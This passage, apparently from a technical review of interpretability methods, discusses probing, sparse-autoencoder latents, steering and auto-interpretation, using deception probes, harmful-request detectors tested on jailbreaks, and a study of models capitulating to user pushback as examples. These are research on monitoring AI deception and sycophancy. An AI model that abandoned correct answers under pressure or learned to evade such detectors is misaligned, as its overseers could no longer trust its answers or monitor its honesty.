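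A third latent separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, though its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Here the probing result is better evidence about the latent than the label is. The two kinds of score can disagree in either direction, so both are worth checking.

A mediocre score can also mislead, because the labels may be wrong. One latent scored only 0.76 on CoLA, an established dataset of sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences on which the latent and the labels disagreed, and found that many labeled grammatical were plainly ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those rejected cases, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression on the full activations did. The vote is fallible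 too, and a probe with thousands of weights may have learned more of the original errors. Still, as when early intelligence tests were compared with schoolteachers' judgments, the criterion was partly worse than the measure.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights can also do part of the work itself. If the same words or situations recur in the training and test data, it can memorise which label goes with each, and its accuracy then reflects how well the activations identify the word or situation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A random tag has no linguistic basis,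 so a probe can only get it right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising.

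Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. Results from an untrained version of the network support this explanation, since a probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6.

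In a hypothetical deception study, the passages come from 50 scenarios, such as a used-car sale or a missed deadline. Each scenario is wholly honest or wholly deceptive, and passages from every scenario appear in both the training and test sets. For the control task, the researcher gives each scenario a random label.

| | Deception task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
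| Probe B | 88% | 55% | 33 points |

Probe A has the higher accuracy, but it can also learn arbitrary labels for scenarios, so much of its 92% may come from recognising scenarios such as the used-car sale. Probe B scores only slightly above chance on the control task but 88% on the real one, so its score is better evidence that the activations carry something general that separates the groups. These results don't show that only 7 of Probe A's percentage points come from deception, because a probe that can memorise may not have done so. Testing on scenarios absent from training would settle the question more directly.

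High selectivity doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting a correlated concept. If the deceptive scenarios all involve money and the honest ones don't, Probe B might be detecting money, and its selectivity would be just as high because the random labels are unrelated to money. A single-latent probe has only one cut-off to adjust, so it can memorise very little and will usually look selective whatever the latent responds to.

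*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method because the random task is unlike language. A word such as "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best possible model of the task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that had 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes on the same data and is a poor absolute standard.

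The control also has to account for any shortcut a probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. An equivalent control for a deception probe might shuffle labels within each scenario or subject.

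### Comparing latents with ordinary probes

If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should have some advantage when data is scarce or misleading, because it can learn fewer irrelevant patterns. Two teams tested this in 2025, and both found that ordinary probes did better.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and repeated the core tests on a Llama model. Their main comparison imitates a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on test data. They ran this once with five ordinary methods and once with latent-based probes added. If latents help, the second run should produce a higher test AUC.

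With plentiful and balanced data, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%. Adding latents did not meaningfully improve average performance. The team also ran tests with up to half the training labels flipped. Validation data would have been unreliable in these tests, so they compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression. The latent-based probe did no better.

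They also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression usually generalized better. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English and 0.64 after the team translated the sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all.

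How often latent-based probes win depends heavily on the baseline. An earlier study from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for latents when it used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made this change, latent-based probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to draw on the whole text.

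Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one practical task, detecting harmful user requests, in more depth. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for a shifted test set, which came from different sources and included jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's refusals) absent from the training prompts. The shifted set also contained harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set.

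The best single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the shifted prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The gap arises partly because the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations lost only 0.002 of AUROC on ordinary test prompts but 0.048 on shifted ones. The comparison may overstate the ordinary probe's advantage, because the team had already used latents to clean the data. One latent that separated the groups well responded to question marks, which occurred only in the harmless prompts.

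Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this result and similar ones elsewhere. Plain probes are only one baseline, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses another by comparing trained autoencoders with random ones.

### Why a worse detector can still have the right label

These comparisons show that latents were of little use as detectors on these tasks, but they are only indirect evidence about what a latent means. A linear probe is trained on the task's correct answers and can combine thousands of weak signals into the direction that best separates the groups, whereas a latent's direction was fixed before anyone chose the task. If a latent responds only to mentions of weapons, the label "weapons" is correct. The latent will still be worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests,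 because many harmful requests involve no weapons and some harmless ones do.

The researcher Sam Marks objected to the DeepMind post that even a perfect autoencoder, with an understandable latent for everything in the activations, might not yield sparse probes that generalise better. Marks argued that the experiments test a claim about classification, which is that classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, replied that it would have been acceptable for the sparse probes to do slightly worse, but that such a wide gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Nanda left open whether the autoencoder was at fault or whether the model does not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept. The post lists both possibilities and adds that latents for misleading patterns may be as easy to find as latents for the right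 ones.

A similar exchange followed *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels). One commenter pointed out that using the same layer for every task favours ordinary probes, because a concept might have its own latent at another layer, and an ordinary probe can make up for a badly chosen layer by combining weak signals. The respondent agreed in principle but doubted that it would change much.

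Marks seems right about the comparison between methods, but a latent's own results can count against its label without any baseline. The drop from 0.99 to 0.64 shows that the "living rooms" latent responds to an English phrase, and this would be true even if every other method had done worse. When a probing study includes shifted test data, a reader who cares about meaning should look at where the latent fails before checking which method scored best.

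### Latents that miss obvious cases

Some failures follow no pattern that a label could capture. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied latents that track a word's first letter, where the right answer is known. In one autoencoder for a small Gemma model, a latent fired on most words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it finds, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, specific to forms of the word "short", fired instead.

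Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions *s* and *t*, at right angles and of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is *s* + *t*. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs both, each with an activity of 1, to rebuild it. If the second latent instead has the direction (*s* + *t*)/√2, it can rebuild the same activation alone:

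$$1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty on the sum of activities falls from 2 to about 1.41 when the S latent does not activate on "short". Training therefore favours that solution, since the S latent still works for other S-words. This can happen whenever one concept always implies another. In a simulation with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only together with another.

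In the Gemma model, switching off the "short" latent affected the model's spelling of that word far more than switching off any other latent. The effect vanished once the researchers removed the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. So the model was still using the first-letter information, but through a latent whose label didn't mention it. The researchers found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only clear cases with a single absorbing latent, so it probably underestimates the problem.

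An average score can hide such gaps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lies are about invoices, and a "deception" latent fires on every lie except those 50. It detects 95% of the lies, but an auditor who relies on it to check a company's accounts would miss every lie about an invoice. Absorption could also explain why the deception latents didn't fire in the party game, since a more specific latent might have fired instead. Researchers can look for absorption by checking the cases that a linear probe gets right and the latent misses.

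### Testing whether the model uses the information

So far the question has been what information the activations contain. To find out whether the model depends on it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and watched what happened. They trained a linear probe for a property and then deleted the probe's direction from the activations. For a single direction *w*, the deletion is:

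$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Afterwards, *w* · *x*′ is zero, so that probe can no longer distinguish the groups. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so they repeated the two steps until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of the model that predicts words.

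Any deletion might damage the model, so the control was to delete the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT, an early language model, which identified about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
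| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information harmed it greatly, much more than the random control did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

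The results for grammatical relations are weaker than they seem. Removing this information meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. The phrase results also need qualifying, because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid each word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than the random control did. The researchers suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can read, so information encoded nonlinearly may survive.

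*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still has separate sections on control tasks and amnesic probing, and recent studies keep finding the same gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) predicted human essay grades from the activations of 25 language models. For longer texts, they also found partly separate directions for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. Yet when an essay had bad grammar, shifting the model's activations along the grammar direction changed its grade only about 2% more than shifting them along another criterion's direction. Each direction was based on at most 12 pairs of essays, so the study could have missed small differences.

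### A capitulation direction in three models

A high enough probing score might be a sign that the model uses a direction, and Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) offer some evidence for this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied capitulation, in which a model answers a trivia question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user objects. For each question on which a model sometimes switched and sometimes held firm, they subtracted its average activations when it held firm from its average activations when it switched. The capitulation direction is the average of these differences across questions.

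Their score is an AUROC. They left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and checked how well it separated switching from holding firm on the question left out. A score of 0.778 therefore means that a case of switching ranks above a case of holding firm about 78% of the time, not that the direction classifies 78% of cases correctly. They report each model's best layer, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. Before collecting data, they set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. After computing the scores, they deleted the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often correct answers flipped on other questions.

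| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the highest-scoring direction had a detectable effect, removing about a quarter of the flips. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, unlike its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction matters to the model. The direction in the smallest model had clearly passed a shuffled-label test, a result many researchers would have accepted as a discovery.

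The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A direction can pass a significance test and have no detectable effect when deleted, as Elazar and colleagues had already found for phrase boundaries. But the result for the smallest model doesn't rule out an effect, because its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the same as in the larger Qwen model. The interval for Llama does exclude such a drop. The estimated effects also don't rise consistently with the score, since the direction at 0.632 reduced flips more than the one at 0.710. The remaining evidence for the first half is that the best of the three probes was the one that worked, which would happen by chance one time in three.

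The three models also differ in size and family, and either difference could explain the result as well as the score does. About 13% of Llama's answers in this test got stuck in repetition, with or without the deletion. The test had no control with random directions, so deleting any direction might have caused some of the drop in the larger Qwen model. For any one question, a switch and a refusal to switch always followed different kinds of objection, so the direction may partly reflect the user's wording. A second analysis in the paper suggested that this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

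The authors decline to generalise a number from three models, and 0.75 and 0.78 are not established thresholds for other concepts. A fairer test would vary probe quality within one model, for instance by computing the direction from fewer questions, and delete each version in turn. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.720, but the authors postponed its deletion test to save money. If the pattern from the first three models holds, deleting that direction should change nothing.

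## Judging what steering success shows

Steering success provides causal evidence, which no probing score can. But a steering experiment tests the effect of the experimenter's intervention, which is usually stronger than anything the latent contributes in normal operation. More than one label for the latent may also predict the same change in the text.

### Adding a direction or fixing a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>*, its column of the decoder matrix, to the activations *x*:

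$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The number α sets the strength. The alternative is to clamp the latent, which means fixing its value at some number *c* whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the part that the autoencoder rebuilds, *x̂*, and the reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*. They change the latent's value in the first part and leave the error as it was. Since the decoder only scales directions and adds them up, this gives

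$$x' = \big(\hat{x} + (c - h_i)\, d_i\big) + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - h_i)\, d_i$$

Clamping is thus an addition whose size depends on how active the latent already was. Keeping the reconstruction error matters because dropping it might change the text by itself.

Templeton and colleagues clamp a latent at every token and measure strength in multiples of the highest value it reached on the autoencoder's training data, typically trying multiples between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. The team suspects this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while the experiment changes only one.

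### One number for three ratings

Someone then has to judge the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, have a language model give each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating *c* is for how well the answer incorporates the concept, the instruction rating *i* for how well it relates to the user's request, and the fluency rating *f* for how well it reads. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

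$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Suppose an experimenter amplifies a "deception" latent while the model answers a request for a bread recipe:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent story about a swindler, with no recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| An ordinary recipe, with no deceit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
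| A clumsily written recipe full of false claims | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A fluent recipe with a hint of deceit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The swindler story and the ordinary recipe both score 0, even though the story is what the label predicts and the recipe suggests that the latent does nothing. The harmonic mean suits someone who wants a usable product, since an answer that ignores the question is useless however well it expresses the concept. Someone judging a label needs the concept rating on its own, with the fluency rating as a check that the model hasn't broken down.

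The score also depends on a search for the best steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. Stronger steering lowered the instruction rating with every method. The published score therefore reflects the best compromise between the three ratings, at a strength that may not occur in the model's normal operation.

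### What the Golden Gate Bridge latent showed

The best-known case of steering is "Golden Gate Claude". When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They consider such results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. The experiment was a risky test of the label, because the label came from texts on which the latent was active and the team intervened where it was inactive.

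The result supports the claim that this direction, at this strength, can make the model write about the bridge. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the latent when it discusses the bridge normally, or what a push of ordinary size would do. Templeton and colleagues are similarly cautious about another experiment, in which they clamped a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum and Claude alternated between racist abuse and disgust at its own words. They don't take this to mean that the model would say such things in normal operation, and they compare it to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist.

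Two latents for code are better evidence than the bridge latent. Clamping the "errors in code" latent at three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Clamping it at minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and predict what the program would have printed without the bug. Both effects are what the label would lead us to expect, and two such effects are harder to explain away than one. The other latent is for addition. When it was clamped at five times its maximum, the model answered that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would output 3, and explained that the function returns a sum. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly that number. When the model worked through code that does add, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated influence on the output, which is some evidence that the model normally uses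 it for addition.

Latents with quite different labels can have the same effect, though. When the team told Claude to forget a word, Claude said it had, although a model of this kind cannot do so. Clamping a latent for "internal conflicts and dilemmas" at twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. An experimenter who had mislabeled the "conflicts" latent as "honesty" and tried only that latent would have counted the result as a success.

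### Comparing latents with simpler ways to steer

A latent that steers well may still have no advantage over a direction easily computed from a few examples. Templeton and colleagues compared the two in a small test of seven concepts. For each concept, they averaged the activations on one or two examples of text with the concept, subtracted the average on a similar number without it, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the latent for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent steered usefully.

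The comparison favoured the latents because Templeton and colleagues chose the seven cases from those in which a latent had already succeeded. The rival directions were also computed from very little data. They acknowledge that other methods may do as well or better with more examples.

AxBench is a larger test. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of public autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models. They gave the supervised methods 144 training examples per concept. The table shows some of their average scores. Detection is scored by AUROC on new texts, and steering by the harmonic mean, from 0 to 2.

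| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| The latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one steered answer in six scored above zero on all three ratings. Asking the model to include the concept did far better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute how well the score for latents reflects what latents can do.

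We learn as little about what a latent means when it does worse than a prompt as when it does worse than a linear probe. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. The average therefore mixes mislabeled latents with correctly labeled ones that do not steer.

The last two rows of the table are more informative about meaning. Choosing the latent that best detects the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table. Its steering score of 0.098 does not show that it failed to find information about the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour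 is not the best way to find those that steer it.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this gap by distinguishing input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. To tell them apart, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix and list the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest as the next word:

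$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here *r* is that token's rank, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The score is close to 1 if steering makes a listed token almost certain.

A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no recognisable effect at moderate strength, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With this latent amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote fluently about a girl's hair.

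The label "primary" is correct for the layer 8 latent if it means that the word has just occurred. The effect of steering fits that meaning, but an evaluator who counted mentions of "primary" would record a failure. Similarly, if a "deception" latent activates when somebody in the text has just lied, amplifying it might make the model write what usually follows a lie, such as an accusation or an excuse, rather than a lie. Failure to steer is therefore poor evidence against the claim that a latent correlates with or encodes a concept. It is somewhat stronger evidence against the claim that the model uses the latent, although the model may use it for something other than choosing words that express the concept.

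Arad and colleagues measured 100 random latents in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and many in the middle layers scored low on both. Since both scores depend on a list of single tokens, they may be poor measures of latents for abstract concepts, which no short list of words captures.

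Dropping latents with low output scores improves steering. In AxBench's test on the larger Gemma model, removing those below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but they use AxBench's published layer 20 score of 0.191 as the baseline, and their own unfiltered rerun scored 0.293. The filter also removes the concepts whose latents perform badly, while the published averages for rival methods still include those concepts. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

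*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) scores detection and steering separately. AI agents search an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for the one that best matches a concept, and the benchmark compares each choice with a latent that experts selected. The selectivity score measures how well a latent separates texts with the concept from similar texts without it. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears in the output when steering with the latent than with no steering or a random direction of the same size, whichever gives more. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Over 20 concepts, the experts' latents averaged 98.92 for selectivity but 57.75 for steering.

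For Portuguese text, the agent GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated Portuguese perfectly from the other texts but fired weakly, at values of 3.5 to 10, where the experts' latent reached 14 to 19. It still steered slightly better than the experts' latent, scoring 88.8 against 85.0, and made the model introduce itself in fluent Portuguese. How strongly a latent fires on a concept is therefore a poor guide to how well steering with it produces that concept. Tan and colleagues set the steering strength separately, so a latent that fires weakly can still be applied at high strength.

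Four other agents chose latents that produced no Portuguese on six test prompts. Tan and colleagues present these as correlates of Portuguese that do not control the output, but they were also poor detectors. One fired more strongly on an English sentence than on its Portuguese original. The other three did not fire on a Portuguese passage about rain but did fire on an English warranty. These cases therefore don't show that a good detector can fail to steer. The experts' averages are better evidence for that.

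The Portuguese latents also complicate the layer-based explanation, because they come from layer 9 of 42, where Arad and colleagues found that output scores are typically near zero. These latents may be exceptions, or the output score may miss latents that work through later layers and change the language of a whole answer without directly favouring particular words.

### Checking that other concepts stay the same

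If amplifying a "deception" latent makes a model lie, it may also make the model hostile, theatrical or careless with facts in general. A test that only counts lies would miss these other effects. It would provide evidence that the intervention affects deception, but not that the effect is specific to deception, which psychometricians call discriminant validity.

*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests for both, using facts about entities such as cities. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use it to transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the latents represent only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The Cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the Isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

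Here too, the average doesn't show which part failed. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 100 on Isolation, and one that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect scores the reverse, so both average 50. However, the intervention avoids a problem with clamping, because its values come from a real input and each latent stays within its normal range.

RAVEL also assumes that a model stores the attributes separately. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) applies the test to countries and continents. After an edit changes Toronto's country to Japan, the model passes only if it still places Toronto in North America. A model that derives the continent from the country would fail, even if the latents represented the country exactly as labelled. RAVEL reports that most attributes were entangled with the continent under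 every method tested. Some of this entanglement may come from the facts themselves. Most time zone names, for example, begin with a continent, so changing the continent should change the time zone.

The essay-scoring study by Huang and colleagues tests selectivity in a task closer to practical use. They started with good essays and had a language model make each one worse on a single criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained graders, working independently, could always tell which criterion had been changed. For each criterion, the team computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations on the original and worsened essays. These directions are supervised, unlike latents, but steering with them works the same way. The team added each direction to the models' activations while the models graded the worsened essays, then measured the change in the expected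 grade, which is the average of the possible grades weighted by the model's probabilities.

Five of the six directions raised the grade of essays with the matching fault, by 0.17 to 0.36 points. These gains alone do not validate the labels, because mismatched directions raised grades almost as much. Across 74,304 comparisons, the matching direction's advantage was only 0.0074 points, or about 2%. Among the seven models that agreed best with human graders, the advantage was 0.011 points. It was larger for the most reliably measured quarter of directions, but still only about 8% of the effect.

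A single overall grade is a weak outcome measure for this test. Suppose a model graded grammar and vocabulary separately and added the results. Raising its vocabulary estimate would increase the total by the same amount on an essay with bad grammar as on any other, so the matching direction would have no advantage there either. Asking the model for a separate grade on each criterion would be a better test, and closer to the one in RAVEL.

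Another control in the study is more convincing. When Huang and colleagues removed the component shared by the directions for all the criteria, what remained no longer raised grades and did about as badly as a random direction. This suggests that most of the effect came from something like general quality. They point out that human graders also let an overall impression influence their separate marks, which psychologists call the halo effect. The models may have learned this from people, but Huang and colleagues cannot tell without human marks for each criterion. Either way, "grammar" would be a misleading name for what the direction does to the grade.

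### Effects through a pathway that is normally dormant

An intervention can also succeed by using a route through the network that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a direction, which means copying the activations' component along it from one prompt to another. With prompts *A* and *B* and a direction *v* of length 1, patching gives

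$$x' = x_A + (v \cdot x_B - v \cdot x_A)\, v$$

Suppose the activations contain two directions at right angles, *u* and *w*. The component along *u* differs between the prompts, but it is causally disconnected because no later part of the network uses it. The component along *w* would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant because it is the same on both prompts. Patching either direction alone therefore does not change the output.

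Now let *v* be (*u* + *w*)/√2. If the component along *u* is 0 on prompt *A* and 6 on prompt *B*, and the component along *w* is 0 on both, then

$$x' = x_A + \frac{6}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{u + w}{\sqrt{2}} = x_A + 3u + 3w$$

Later layers ignore 3*u* but respond to 3*w*, a value that occurs on neither prompt. The direction *v* differs between the prompts because of *u*, and patching it changes the output because of *w*. *v* therefore only seems to carry the information that the model uses, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion.

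Copying the whole activation vector from *B* to *A* would reveal the problem in this example, since *w* would stay at 0 and the output would not change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out a similar mismatch between partial and full patching in Makelov and colleagues' own results. In a task where the model has to choose the right one of two names, patching an illusory direction reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer that contains the direction increased it slightly, by 8%. The paper adds that patching a single direction in this way never changes the activations by more than the natural difference between the two prompts, so keeping an intervention to a normal size does not prevent the illusion.

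Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it. They also argue that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Consistent with the first point, *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that the direction Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also has a larger effect than patching the entire state at the same place. A mismatch between the effect of a direction and that of the entire state is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove an illusion.

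Whether a direction is dormant also depends on the prompts. A pathway for lying would be dormant in any set of prompts where the model never lies. So an experimenter who amplifies a "deception" latent during requests for recipes may well be using a dormant pathway, even if the label is right. To test whether the model uses that pathway when it lies, the experimenter has to intervene in cases where it lies, for instance by copying the latent's value from a truthful answer into a lie and checking whether the lie disappears.

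The illusion is most likely when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect, because training can then produce combinations such as *u* + *w*. An autoencoder's training does not reward effects on the output, so its latents are less prone to the illusion. But a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps the one that steers best is also selecting for effect, and should test that latent on cases where the model shows the behaviour without steering.

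## Judging what auto-interpretation scores show

An auto-interpretation score depends on both the latent and the sentence used to describe it. A low score may mean that the latent responds to nothing coherent, or only that the sentence describes it badly. A high score means that the sentence predicts the latent's activity on the test texts, so how much the score shows depends heavily on how the evaluator picked those texts.

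### Writing the explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up latents and their labels, runs a variant of it. For each latent, a language model called the explainer read 40 passages that activated the latent and wrote a description. The passages came from a ten-million-token sample of web text. Each was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed.

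The passages shown to the explainer affect its descriptions. When it saw only the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that fitted weaker activations less well. Showing it passages from the whole range of activations made some descriptions too broad to be informative. An evaluator who also tests only on the strongest activations will not notice that a description fails on the rest.

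### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A second language model, the judge, then uses the explanation to make predictions about new passages. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023, the judge estimates how active the latent is at each token *t*. The score is the correlation between the estimates *â* and the true activities *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

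A typical test, as in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses five strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

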